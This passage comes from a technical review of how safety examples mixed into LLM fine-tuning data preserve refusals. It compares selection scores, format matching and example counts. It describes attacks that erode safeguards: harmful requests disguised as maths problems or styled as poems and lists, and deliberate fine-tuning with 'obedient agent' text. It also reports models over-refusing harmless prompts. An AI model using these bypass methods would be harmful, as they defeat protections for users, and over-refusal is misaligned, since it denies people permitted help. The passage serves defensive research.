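$$s^l(d) = \cos\big(h^l(d), C_r^l\big) - \cos\big(h^l(d), C_c^l\big)$$

3. Average the scores over all L layers to get R(d). This avoids having to decide which layer matters most.
4. Calculate R for the prompt x with the safety example's answer, y_ref, and again with the model's own answer, y_own. The safety adaptation score (SAS) is the difference:

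$$\mathrm{SAS} = R(x, y_{\text{ref}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}})$$

The formula has a simple geometric meaning. A cosine ignores the length of the vectors, so we can scale each one to length 1. Let u be the scaled hidden state, and r and c the scaled refusal and compliance centres. The score for one layer is then u·r − u·c, or u·(r − c), and the full score becomes

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(u_{\text{ref}}^l - u_{\text{own}}^l\big) \cdot \big(r^l - c^l\big)$$

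The first bracket is the change in the hidden state when the example's answer replaces the model's own, and the second is the direction from compliance to refusal. The score is therefore high when the replacement moves the hidden state far towards refusal.

Suppose a model has only two layers and answers a harmful prompt that the safety example refuses. The numbers below are invented cosine similarities. For each layer, the first is the similarity to the refusal centre and the second to the compliance centre.

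| Answer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Average, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety example's refusal | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Model's own answer | 0.65 − 0.75 = −0.10 | 0.60 − 0.66 = −0.06 | −0.08 |

The safety adaptation score is 0.15 − (−0.08) = 0.23. If the model had already refused with an R of 0.17, the score would be −0.02 and the example would rank much lower.

In the published examples, a request about defacing Mount Rushmore scored 0.24, the difference between the R of the example's refusal (0.14) and that of the model's own answer (−0.10). A request about robbing the Louvre, which the model already refused, scored −0.02. An example whose supposedly safe answer complies with a request about slipping an insect into someone's food scored −0.27. The measure can therefore give low ranks to examples with bad answers as well as to prompts the model already refuses.

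A high score doesn't always mean that the model gave dangerous help. In the Mount Rushmore case, the model called the question thought-provoking and then warned that defacing the monument is illegal, although Zhang and colleagues say the answer also contained harmful suggestions. In another high-scoring case, the excerpt they print only advises against insulting someone's appearance. The score may partly reflect whether the model gave a warning instead of flatly refusing.

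### Does the model's own answer add anything?

To test whether comparing with the model's own answer helped, Zhang and colleagues selected 100 examples by the full score and another 100 by R(x, y_ref) alone. The second method favours strong refusals whether or not the model needs them. The table gives the average ASR over three test sets.

| Safety data and model | Strength of the example's refusal only | Full score |
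|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Llama 3 | 3.36% | 0.67% |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 | 2.26% | 0.95% |
| Aegis, Mistral | 4.67% | 1.76% |
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 | 6.74% | 3.22% |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 | 2.53% | 1.63% |
| BeaverTails, Mistral | 45.36% | 40.22% |

The full score gave a lower average in all six cases, by 0.9 to 5.1 points. Most of these differences are small for single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain why all six go in the same direction. The results suggest that difficulty matters even among strong refusals. They aren't directly comparable with the main experiment, because Zhang and colleagues don't say which task data they used here, and most of the rates are lower than the method's lowest rate on the seven tasks in that experiment.

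### Rewriting the model's failures

GR-SAP, in which the starting model writes its own safety data, provides the clearest evidence for using hard examples in rehearsal. Fang and colleagues compared dropping examples with unsafe answers to having the model refuse the same requests and training on the refusals. The table gives Llama 3's share of harmful answers, averaged over five tasks, with standard deviations across repeated runs.

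| Training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.73% |
| Task data only | 6.28% ± 0.25 |
| Task data and safety examples, unsafe answers kept | 5.99% ± 0.93 |
| Task data and safety examples, unsafe answers dropped | 4.99% ± 0.85 |
| Task data and safety examples, unsafe answers rewritten as refusals | 0.58% ± 0.28 |

Dropping the unsafe answers left only prompts that the model already handled safely, and several hundred of these helped only slightly. Rewriting the unsafe answers helped much more. The choice hardly affected OLMo 2 (0.50% with rewriting and 0.55% without), probably because it had very few failures to correct.

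Difficulty may not explain the whole gap for Llama 3. The rewritten answers were responses to a direct instruction to refuse, while the others only had to pass a safety check and could include harmless compliance. So the rewritten set probably contained more refusals as well as harder prompts. A cleaner test would use refusals for every prompt and vary only the difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did.

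Discarding prompts that lack a usable refusal can also remove a large part of the data. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed their model to refuse each harmful prompt, but after one attempt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) still had no usable refusal. Repeated attempts with progressively stronger instructions reduced that number to 79. The researchers suggest that the prompts lost after one attempt may be the hardest, and so the ones a developer has most reason to keep.

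### Preserving old refusals or teaching new ones

In the Llama 3 results, easy examples seem to preserve existing behaviour, but only weakly. Fine-tuning on task data alone raised the share of harmful answers by 2.55 percentage points, and adding only the examples with safe answers undid about half of that increase. Results varied between runs, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

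Models learn something new from hard examples, since GR-SAP's rewritten refusals left Llama 3 safer than it was before fine-tuning. In the test of the safety adaptation score, the best Aegis examples reduced Llama 3's attack success rate on one list of harmful requests from 12.75% to 2%, and Mistral's from 65.5% to 3%.

Hard prompts may also preserve old refusals. Since many refusals share an opening, training the model strongly towards "I cannot" on a hard prompt should also reinforce that opening on prompts it already refuses. Testing this would require separate results for the test prompts that the starting model refused and those it answered, which none of these studies report. The overall ASR could fall even if the model lost some old refusals, as long as it gained more new ones.

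The distinction matters because a developer may not want new refusals. One request that Fang and colleagues count as difficult was to describe a murder scene in vivid detail for a crime novel, and Llama 3 agreed. Many people would consider that reasonable, and training the model to refuse it would make the model less useful to novelists. Prompts that a model answers are more likely than others to be borderline or wrongly labelled harmful, so a developer should check that the hardest ones deserve a refusal. Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so their results don't show whether their method makes a model refuse reasonable requests more often.

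### Coverage against difficulty

Only Zhang and colleagues have tested the two criteria against each other in a rehearsal experiment. They compared balanced and prototype sampling with selecting the examples that had the highest safety adaptation scores. All three methods used only refusals of harmful prompts. The table gives the average ASR over seven tasks.

| Safety data and model | Balanced | Prototypes | Highest adaptation scores |
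|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 | 27.89% | 31.13% | 13.70% |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 | 22.65% | 27.68% | 12.29% |
| BeaverTails, Mistral | 71.72% | 69.43% | 62.43% |
| Aegis, Llama 3 | 6.04% | 6.81% | 4.31% |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 | 5.65% | 7.74% | 4.64% |
| Aegis, Mistral | 32.90% | 32.65% | 29.96% |

Selection by score gave the lowest ASR every time. Its lead was large with BeaverTails but only one to three points with Aegis. About two-thirds of Llama 3's gain over balanced sampling with Aegis came from the coding task. Because the score also favours strong refusals, some of its advantage with BeaverTails may come from avoiding poor answers rather than from choosing harder prompts.

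The smaller differences deserve little weight. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and another table in their paper gives Llama 3's ASR with the selected examples as 5.48% for Aegis and 17.19% for BeaverTails. With the higher Aegis figure, the lead over balanced sampling nearly disappears. The task results also seem to contain a copying error. For both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the method's accuracy on six of the seven tasks is the same to two decimal places regardless of the safety dataset. The lead with BeaverTails is large enough to remain despite these discrepancies.

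Prompts can be chosen for both coverage and difficulty. GR-SAP's examples cover 38 kinds of harm, and when Zhang and colleagues selected from them by score instead of at random, ASR fell by 8.6 points for Llama 3, 5.2 for Qwen2.5 and 3.3 for Mistral. Selecting for difficulty therefore still helps when the pool is broad, although the selected examples may have come from only a few of the 38 kinds. Choosing the hardest prompts within each category would combine the two criteria, but nobody appears to have tested this.

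## Should the examples look like the fine-tuning task?

Safety examples usually protect a model better when they share the format and style of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, a model may refuse a plainly worded harmful request but answer a similar one phrased like its new task. Ordinary safety examples only partly prevent this. Matching helps most when all the task data follow one distinctive style, and adds little when the data are varied.

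### Harmful requests inside maths problems

Lyu and colleagues demonstrated the gap in 2024. They again trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K for six epochs, but this time added one pass through the Bianchi safety examples. Most of these examples are one-sentence commands, like the requests in DirectHarm4, the team's own list of harmful prompts. The team also had GPT-4 write 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. In one, Billy is working out how much beer to buy for ten friends, and the final question is how he should write a post urging them to hold a drunk-driving competition.

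The table gives ASR for two prompt templates, the fixed text that software wraps around each user's message. Each result uses the same template in training and testing.

| Template | Harmful prompts | Before fine-tuning | Maths data only | Maths data and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Direct requests | 2.75% | 11.00% | 0.25% |
| Plain chat | Maths-styled | 4% | 22% | 14% |
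| Alpaca | Direct requests | 4.75% | 46.42% | 1.25% |
| Alpaca | Maths-styled | 4% | 41% | 13% |

The safety examples reduced ASR on direct requests to below its starting level, and to 0% on AdvBench. On the maths-styled prompts, ASR was still more than three times as high as before fine-tuning. This evidence is narrow, because all 100 prompts are built on a single request for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour. The results with safety examples also come from only one run.

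### Why the wording matters

As with context confusion, the likely cause is that training on one prompt also changes the model's response to prompts with similar internal states. A simplified model shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose a prompt's hidden state is the sum of a content vector c and a form vector f, and the model refuses when the score w·(c + f) is high. Training on the task changes w by −α(c_task + f_task), which lowers the score for task prompts. Safety examples change w by +β(c_harm + f_safe). If the content and form vectors all have length 1 and any two different ones are orthogonal, the refusal score changes as follows.

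| Prompt | With plainly worded safety examples | With safety examples in the task's form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 2β | β |
| Harmful, in the task's form | β − α | 2β − α |
| Harmless task question | −2α | β − 2α |

When α is between β and 2β, plainly worded examples strengthen refusals of plain requests but make the model more likely to answer harmful requests in the task's form. Matched examples protect against both, but they protect less against plain requests than plainly worded examples do, and they make the model more likely to refuse the task itself. Real networks don't separate content from form this neatly, so the table shows only the direction of each effect.

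### Changing the template after training

If the template is part of the form the model learns to answer, changing it after training should restore some refusals. Lyu and colleagues proposed Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST), a strategy based on this idea. The developer fine-tunes the model without a safety prompt (a standing instruction to answer safely) and adds one at deployment.

Fine-tuning on GSM8K with Llama's recommended safety prompt in both training and use raised the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 from 0% to 18.08%, averaged over three runs. Training with the plain template and adding the safety prompt only in use, a method called PTST, gave an ASR of 1.08%, although maths accuracy was 30.00% instead of 33.51%. On the maths-styled prompts, PTST gave an ASR of 5% without safety examples and 4% with them, compared with 12% for training with safety examples and keeping the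 safety prompt throughout.

Switching to a different template is not enough by itself. Training with the plain template and then switching to the Alpaca template gave an ASR of 20.50% on DirectHarm4, worse than the 11.00% from keeping the plain template. The content of the safety prompt must therefore matter as well as the mismatch between templates.

### Rewriting safety examples in the task's format

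Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, changed the safety examples instead of the template. They were mainly concerned with customers who use a company's fine-tuning service to deliberately weaken a model's refusals with data that look harmless. For example, a customer could reword multiple-choice questions as commands, or add the "obedient agent" text that Qi and colleagues had used. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the reworded data.

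In their paraphrase defence, a second language model receives four examples from the customer's data and one safety example. It rewrites the safety example in the style and phrasing of the customer's data while keeping the content of the safe answer. The team tested this on Llama-2-7b-Chat with PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and safety examples made up half of the mixture. The table gives ASR on AdvBench.

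| Form of the PIQA data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Rewritten safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Obedient agent" text | 8.27% | 25.19% | 0.19% |
| Reworded as commands | 64.42% | 42.88% | 0.19% |
| Both changes | 79.81% | 77.12% | 0.19% |

An ASR of 0.19% means one harmful answer to 520 prompts. The results were just as good on two other datasets, and in most cases a mixing ratio of 1% kept ASR below 5%. For GPT-3.5 with a ratio of 10%, rewritten examples reduced ASR to 0% on all three manipulated versions of PIQA, whereas ordinary examples left it at 23.85% on the "obedient agent" version. Llama's accuracy on the standard PIQA questions barely changed, from 81.18% to 80.58%. However, rewritten examples usually caused more refusals of harmless XSTest prompts than ordinary ones.

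The case for rewriting safety examples is weaker when the customer is honest. Fine-tuning on standard task data left no safety problem to fix on AdvBench. On a second set of harmful questions, models trained with ordinary safety examples had an ASR of 0% to 3% across the three datasets, compared with 9% to 19% for models trained with rewritten examples. These are single runs, but the difference fits the simplified model, in which matching the examples to the task loses some protection against plain requests.

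### The paraphrase defence with ordinary task data

Zhang and colleagues disputed the conclusion that honest users are unlikely to make a model unsafe by training it on ordinary tasks. They attributed that conclusion to the use of a low learning rate and models with strong initial safeguards. At ten times that learning rate, ordinary task data made all three of their models less safe, so their experiments test the paraphrase defence against greater damage. They rewrote the safety examples with Llama 2 13B and again mixed them in at a ratio of 1%. The table compares the average ASR for the rewritten examples with that for random examples.

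| Safety data and model | No safety data | Random examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Llama 3 | 20.24% | 59.23% | 20.46% |
| BeaverTails, Qwen2.5 | 19.06% | 50.08% | 17.69% |
| BeaverTails, Mistral | 78.75% | 88.31% | 72.59% |
| Aegis, Llama 3 | 20.24% | 7.50% | 6.07% |
| Aegis, Qwen2.5 | 19.06% | 13.77% | 9.59% |
| Aegis, Mistral | 78.75% | 37.77% | 30.14% |

Rewriting undid most of the harm from BeaverTails, but for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 the result was about the same as using no safety data. Format may not be the main reason for the improvement, because the rewriting model may have replaced some of the compliant answers with refusals. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

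Aegis gives a fairer test of format because its examples already helped before they were rewritten. The rewritten examples gave a lower ASR than random ones for every model on the five maths and multiple-choice tasks. They made little difference on programming and translation, except that Qwen2.5's ASR after programming training rose from 3.19% to 18.60%. A rigid question format may be easier to copy than the form of a coding request.

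Zhang and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests that don't imitate the tasks, so the gains with Aegis show that matched examples can also protect against them. The simplified model doesn't predict this, because it assumes that task training doesn't change how models respond to plainly worded requests. In these runs it clearly did, and examples in the task's format may have countered the damage more directly.

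### Matching the style of the request

Asking for a harmless format, such as a list or a poem, can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful prompt. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues collected 2,134 harmful prompts from seven test sets and had GPT-4o reduce each one to its core content, so that "create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". The attack success rate was higher on the full prompts for 32 of the 36 models. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of style, because a bare phrase is not clearly a request and a model can respond with a harmless description.

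The team got better evidence by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions reworded to ask for a list or a poem. ASR rose most on harmful prompts that asked for the same style, whether the style request came at the beginning or the end. It also rose on harmful prompts that asked for a list in different words. It rose much less on prompts that shared only the word "create" with the training data, so the model had apparently learned to associate the style itself, rather than a particular phrase, with answering.

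Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 list or poem instructions, each time adding 50 of the Bianchi safety examples reworded in one style. Only examples in the same style as the task data kept ASR from rising in both cases. The original examples and versions with the style removed also helped with the list data, but matching made a much larger difference with the poem data. Adding more matched examples lowered ASR further but reduced the gain in answer quality, so they settled on 50, about 0.5% of the mixture.

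They call the resulting method SafeStyle. For datasets without a single style, GPT-4o extracts the style phrases from the instructions. The method draws ten two-word sequences from these phrases, favouring common ones, and GPT-4o works one or more of them into each safety example. The table gives the percentage-point change in Llama 3.1's ASR after fine-tuning. In the first four rows, the harmful test prompts contain requests for the same style as the training data. The opening-token penalty is the one Qi and colleagues used.

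| Fine-tuning data | No defence | Ordinary safety examples | Paraphrase defence | Opening-token penalty | PTST | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | +0.5 | +2.0 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | +0.6 | +11.2 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | +7.3 | −1.0 | +17.2 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −6.5 | +31.0 | −8.6 |
| Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −2.2 | +11.2 | −4.5 |
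| Alpaca | +4.8 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −4.5 | −4.9 |

Across three models and eight datasets, SafeStyle gave the lowest attack success rate in 23 of 24 comparisons, but many of its leads were small. It beat ordinary safety examples by less than one point for every model on Dolly, and by one to six points on Alpaca. The instructions in these datasets are varied, so fine-tuning on them doesn't teach the model to link one style with answering. The ordinary safety examples are also varied, so matching their style to the task helps less.

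The tests on single styles are also close to a best case, because the training data, safety examples and harmful test prompts all used the same style phrase. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal directly, but answer quality on harmless prompts in the trained style stayed close to that of the other defences, so the model probably hadn't learned to refuse every poem or legal document.

PTST probably did poorly on most of these styles because the style comes from the user's message, which a new template leaves unchanged. The paraphrase defence's weak results are harder to explain, since it worked in the experiments by Eiras and colleagues. It may have done poorly here because a model asked to imitate the general phrasing of four examples doesn't always include the request for a poem or a news story, whereas SafeStyle inserts that request by design.

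### When likeness makes refusals less durable

A model appears to end up less safe after fine-tuning if the data originally used to make it safe resemble the task. To control those data, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) built their own aligned models in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained Llama 2 base models on 52,000 general conversations and a set of harmful BeaverTails prompts with answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat. For each fine-tuning dataset, they ranked 7,774 of these prompt-answer pairs by how closely their hidden states resembled those of the dataset. They aligned separate models with the 5,000 most similar pairs, the 5,000 least similar, 5,000 random ones or the full set, and fine-tuned them all on the same task. The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

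| Model and task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% | 32.33% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% | 29.67% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.84% | 53.33% | 48.67% | 38.00% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.33% | 76.33% | 70.00% | 53.33% |

The 10.33-point gap in the last row is the paper's headline result, but part of it may have existed before fine-tuning. At that stage, the 13B models aligned with similar data gave harmful answers to 16.67% of prompts on average, compared with 10.33% for those aligned with dissimilar data. The 7B models started almost equal, and their gaps after fine-tuning were only three to five points. In one test with explicitly harmful fine-tuning data, the models aligned with similar data gave fewer harmful answers. They gave more in most of the other tests, including one with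 a 20-point gap for a small Gemma model, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The full set protected better than the 5,000 least similar examples in every row, even though it includes the most similar ones, so similar alignment data don't seem harmful in themselves. They may add less lasting protection than the same number of dissimilar examples.

### Do the findings conflict?

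The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern data used at different times. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when alignment data and task data activate the same parts of a network, fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't correct this change because the alignment data are no longer in the training mixture. A rehearsal example stays in the mixture, and it trains the model to refuse more strongly as the refusal becomes less likely. If the example resembles the task data, it also activates those shared parts of the network, so it can repair the refusals that fine-tuning damages.

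These experiments also define similarity differently. SafeStyle keeps the harmful request and changes the style in which the prompt asks for an answer. Hsiung and colleagues compute similarity from the hidden state at the end of each answer, so their score combines topic, form and type of answer. Choosing the most similar examples may also produce a less varied set, which could explain some of the difference.

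Hsiung and colleagues also tried rehearsal, adding ordinary Bianchi examples equal to 3% of the Alpaca data. Rehearsal lowered the 7B model's harmfulness from 44.67% to 27.67% when the earlier alignment data was similar to the fine-tuning data, and from 39.67% to 17.33% when it was dissimilar. Dissimilar alignment data and rehearsal can therefore work together. The team didn't vary the style of the rehearsal examples, so we don't know whether examples matched to the fine-tuning task would have done better.

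Hsiung and colleagues recommend that a company with several candidate models compare each model's alignment data with the customer's dataset and choose the model whose data is least similar. Most developers start from a finished model whose alignment data they can't see, so they control only the rehearsal examples. For a task with a distinctive format, a mixture of plainly worded and task-styled examples seems the safest choice, since each type did better than the other in at least one test.

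## How many examples are enough, and what do they cost?

For a general fine-tuning set of about 20,000 examples, 250 to 500 good safety examples provide most of the safety benefit. Beyond that, harmfulness falls only slightly while the model refuses more and more harmless requests. With a poor safety dataset, adding examples can make the model steadily less safe. Over-refusal is the main drawback of rehearsal, and training on harmless prompts that look harmful reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

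### From 50 to 1,000 examples

The most detailed results come from Pham and colleagues. The harmfulness scores given earlier fell from 2.16 with 50 random examples to 0.57 with 1,000. The table gives Llama 2 7B's ASR on harmful prompts reworded to get around a model's safeguards. Without safety examples, ASR was an estimated 58%.

| Safety examples | Mixing ratio | Random | Refusals only, balanced by harm |
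|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.73% ± 2.48 | 46.94% ± 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.50% | 38.67% ± 3.32 | 31.42% ± 4.09 |
| 150 | 0.74% | 27.39% ± 3.67 | 20.39% ± 2.95 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.36% ± 2.13 | 11.87% ± 1.49 |
| 350 | 1.7% | 10.54% ± 1.40 | 9.82% ± 1.04 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.70% ± 0.91 | 7.79% ± 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.12% ± 0.88 | 6.25% ± 0.73 |

Most of the reduction in harmfulness comes from the first few hundred examples. With random selection, 250 examples reduced harmfulness 79% as much as 1,000 did, and the last 500 lowered the harmfulness score by only 0.07. Careful selection helped most at 100 and 150 examples, where it lowered the attack success rate by about seven points. From 350 examples on, the difference was less than one point and within the margin of error.

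Adding more examples can also make up for not selecting them. With 250 random examples, the harmfulness score was 0.95, lower than the 1.19 that the best selection method reached with 150. Based on interpolation between the random results, 150 balanced refusals worked about as well as 205 random examples would. At the price Pham and colleagues paid to generate refusals with GPT-4o mini, the extra 55 would cost about one cent. This works only with a good pool, such as the Bianchi set, where most answers already refuse.

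The number of examples at which selection stops mattering also depends on the model. With 100 examples, selection made almost no difference for Mistral, which scored 0.72 with random selection and 0.70 with balanced refusals. The gap was larger for the base version of Llama 3, which scored 1.80 and 1.57.

### The 41% headline

Pham and colleagues probably misplaced a decimal point in the abstracts of both their preprint and their published paper, where they report a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% with only 0.05% more data. Of 20,000 examples, 0.05% is ten, and the smallest number they tested was 50. The 41% matches their result with 100 examples, or 0.5%, where the harmfulness score fell from 2.37 to 1.39.

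That result is also the best from the seven methods at that size. The method assigned each refusal to the kind of harm whose BeaverTails examples it most resembled, then kept the closest matches. With 150 examples, it scored 1.44, slightly worse than with 100, so the 1.39 is probably partly due to luck. Balanced refusals, which the team tested repeatedly, reduced harmfulness by 33% with 100 examples, compared with 22% for random examples.

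### Number, share and passes

Studies with similar numbers of safety examples can still differ greatly in how often the model trains on them, because that also depends on the examples' share of the mixture and the number of passes over the data.

| Experiment | Distinct safety examples | Mixing ratio | Passes | Safety examples seen in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, 250 examples | 250 | 1.2% | 3 | 750 |
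| Bianchi and colleagues, 500 examples | 500 | 2.4% | up to 4 | up to 2,000 |
| Kim and Kim, main experiment | 256 | 20% | 10 | 2,560 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GSM8K | about 72 | 1% | 1 | about 72 |

The number of distinct safety examples limits how many kinds of request they can cover, while the mixing ratio determines how often the model trains on them. Pham and colleagues updated the model after every batch of 128 examples. With 50 safety examples in the data, about 73% of batches would contain none, so most updates would use only task data. With 250, that share would fall to about 20%.

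More passes over the data repeat the task and safety examples equally, so the balance between them stays the same. Each additional pass also helps less, because an example changes the model less as the model learns it.

None of these experiments varied the three quantities separately. Pham and colleagues kept the task data fixed, so the number of safety examples and their share rose together. A developer with only 2,000 task examples therefore can't tell whether to add 25 safety examples to keep the same ratio or 250 to keep the same number. Pham and colleagues warn that the effect may differ for much smaller or larger datasets.

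A direct test would compare 500 different examples with 50 examples repeated ten times, at the same mixing ratio. The repeated examples should do almost as well if rehearsal works mainly by keeping the opening words shared by refusals likely, but clearly worse if the model needs examples of many kinds of harm.

### When a larger share makes a model less safe

GR-SAP is the clearest case of too much safety data. Fang and colleagues varied the mixing ratio of safety data from 0% to 30% for OLMo 2 and Llama 3, using examples the models had written themselves. A ratio of 10% was enough to preserve safety on every task. For OLMo 2, that ratio lowered the share of harmful answers to the adversarial WildJailbreak prompts from 2.94% to 1.67% after training on GSM8K and from 3.02% to 1.38% after training on MATH, a harder set of math problems.

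In most cases, harmfulness rose again as the ratio approached 30%. The largest reported increases were for Llama 3 on the same adversarial prompts, from 0.86% to 8.07% with GSM8K and from 0.62% to 4.54% with MATH. Even 8.07% is well below the 22.88% that Llama 3 reached with no safety data.

Fang and colleagues suggest that a large volume of added data introduces noise that makes the model worse at distinguishing which requests to refuse, but they report no experiment that tests this. Another explanation is possible because the sweep also changed the amount of task data. They kept the total number of training examples fixed, so for GSM8K, raising the share of safety examples from 10% to 30% increased their number from about 717 to 2,150 and cut the task examples from about 6,451 to 5,018. However, less training on the task should, if anything, have reduced the damage.

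The mix of safety examples may also have changed. The method normally takes half of them from requests the model first answered unsafely. At 30%, that would require about 1,075 such requests, and the pool may not have held that many. More of the examples would then be answers the model already gave, including harmless compliance, which trains it away from refusing. The paper doesn't report how many examples of each kind it used at each ratio, so this explanation is also untested.

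Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio for three models fine-tuned on GSM8K and present the results only as graphs. Adding more random BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, but selecting examples by their safety adaptation score largely prevented this. A small number of Aegis examples greatly reduced ASR, but in some cases adding more raised it again. Their explanation, again a guess, is that the selected examples covered too few kinds of harm and the model overfitted to them.

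### Why quantity can't make up for bad answers

The gradient formula helps explain the BeaverTails result. Suppose a single token decides whether the model refuses, and the model gives that token probability p. A fraction q of the safety examples comply with the request, and the rest refuse. Each refusal pushes the token's score up with strength 1 − p, and each compliant answer pushes it down with strength p. With λ as the weight on the safety data, the total push is

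$$\lambda\big[(1-q)(1-p) - qp\big] = \lambda(1 - q - p)$$

The examples push p up when it is below 1 − q and down when it is above. A larger λ strengthens the push in either direction. If 30% of the answers comply, 1 − q is 0.70, so the examples would help a model that refuses half the time but harm one that refuses 95% of the time. Adding more examples would harm the second model faster.

This fits the finding that BeaverTails did the least damage to Mistral, which started with the weakest safeguards. It also means a developer should compare a dataset with the starting model before deciding how much to add. If the model already refuses the prompts more reliably than the dataset's answers do, the developer should clean the dataset first. The calculation treats all prompts as alike, so it can't predict the exact point at which a real dataset becomes harmful.

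### The cost in refused requests

General benchmarks can fail to show that too many safety examples have made a model overcautious. When Bianchi and colleagues included 2,000 safety examples in LLaMA 7B's fine-tuning data, the model kept its general ability. On a test of general instructions, an automatic judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 33.00% of the time, compared with 30.17% when it was trained without safety examples. But it responded with unnecessary caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest.

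When two of the researchers compared answers to these prompts blind, they often preferred those from the model without safety training. A developer who tests only general ability would therefore see no reason to stop at 500 examples.

Pham and colleagues also found that over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of safety examples, while the safety gains shrank. They take this as a reason to use a small, well-chosen set. But they show over-refusal only as curves, so their results don't show exactly when the increase in over-refusal outweighs the safety gains.

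Choosing better examples may not avoid over-refusal either. In the GSM8K experiments by Zhang and colleagues, safer models generally refused more harmless XSTest prompts. Over-refusal may therefore depend on how strongly the examples change the model, as well as on how many there are. A fair comparison of two selection methods would measure their over-refusal at the same ASR, but none of these papers reports one.

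Adding safety examples usually has little effect on accuracy at the fine-tuning task. At a mixing ratio of 10%, Fang and colleagues found that their examples changed accuracy by less than two points for OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on all five tasks. Mistral's average accuracy fell more, from 82.35% to 73.09% on WinoGrande and from 56.93% to 52.71% on medical questions. Its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 8.49 and 3.75 points, so the average loss is uncertain, and a developer who trains only once could see a larger one.

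### Adding harmless prompts that look harmful

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models over-refused because the training data contained too few harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. The 20,000 Alpaca instructions were nearly all harmless, but few mentioned killing or shooting. A model could fit all the data by refusing whenever it saw an alarming word.

Gupta and colleagues tested the remedy in the experiment described earlier, which alternated harmful adversarial prompts, often framed as role-play or a hypothetical story, with harmless look-alikes. They collected four answers to each look-alike from the model they were about to train. If at least one answer was not a refusal, they kept the prompt and trained the model on such an answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this kept 91% of the look-alikes.

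The table shows the share of harmless prompts the models refused. In the rows with harmful prompts, the models trained on a random half of the suitable harmful prompts. In the second row for each model, the ordinary prompts had no adversarial wording, and that run used as much training data as the run with look-alikes.

| Model | Training data | Look-alikes from WildJailbreak | Look-alikes from WildGuardMix | Ordinary harmless prompts |
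|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary prompts only | 30.5% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmful prompts only | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmful prompts and look-alikes | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary prompts only | 15.2% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful prompts only | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
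| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful prompts and look-alikes | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

Training on look-alikes cut over-refusal by 34 to 49 points on the two adversarial test sets. On the first set, the larger model refused no more often than it did after training on ordinary prompts alone. This is close to a best case because both the test set and the training look-alikes came from WildJailbreak. On the second set, it still refused 39.8% of the look-alikes, almost twice its original rate. The smaller model refused more than half of the look-alikes in each set.

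The simplified model of content and form from the previous section shows why this should help. Training on refusals of harmful prompts changes the refusal weights by β(c_harm + f), where f is the adversarial style. Training on helpful answers to harmless prompts in the same style changes them by −β(c_harmless + f). The two changes sum to β(c_harm − c_harmless), so the style cancels out and only the content affects whether the model refuses.

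The cancellation is incomplete, perhaps because the harmless look-alikes change the model less than the harmful prompts do. The 8-billion-parameter model already answered the look-alikes about 82% of the time, so it had less to learn from them than from harmful prompts it tended to answer. This would also explain why over-refusal stayed higher when Gupta and colleagues trained on the hardest half of the harmful prompts. If so, using more look-alikes than harmful prompts might help, but the researchers tried only equal numbers.

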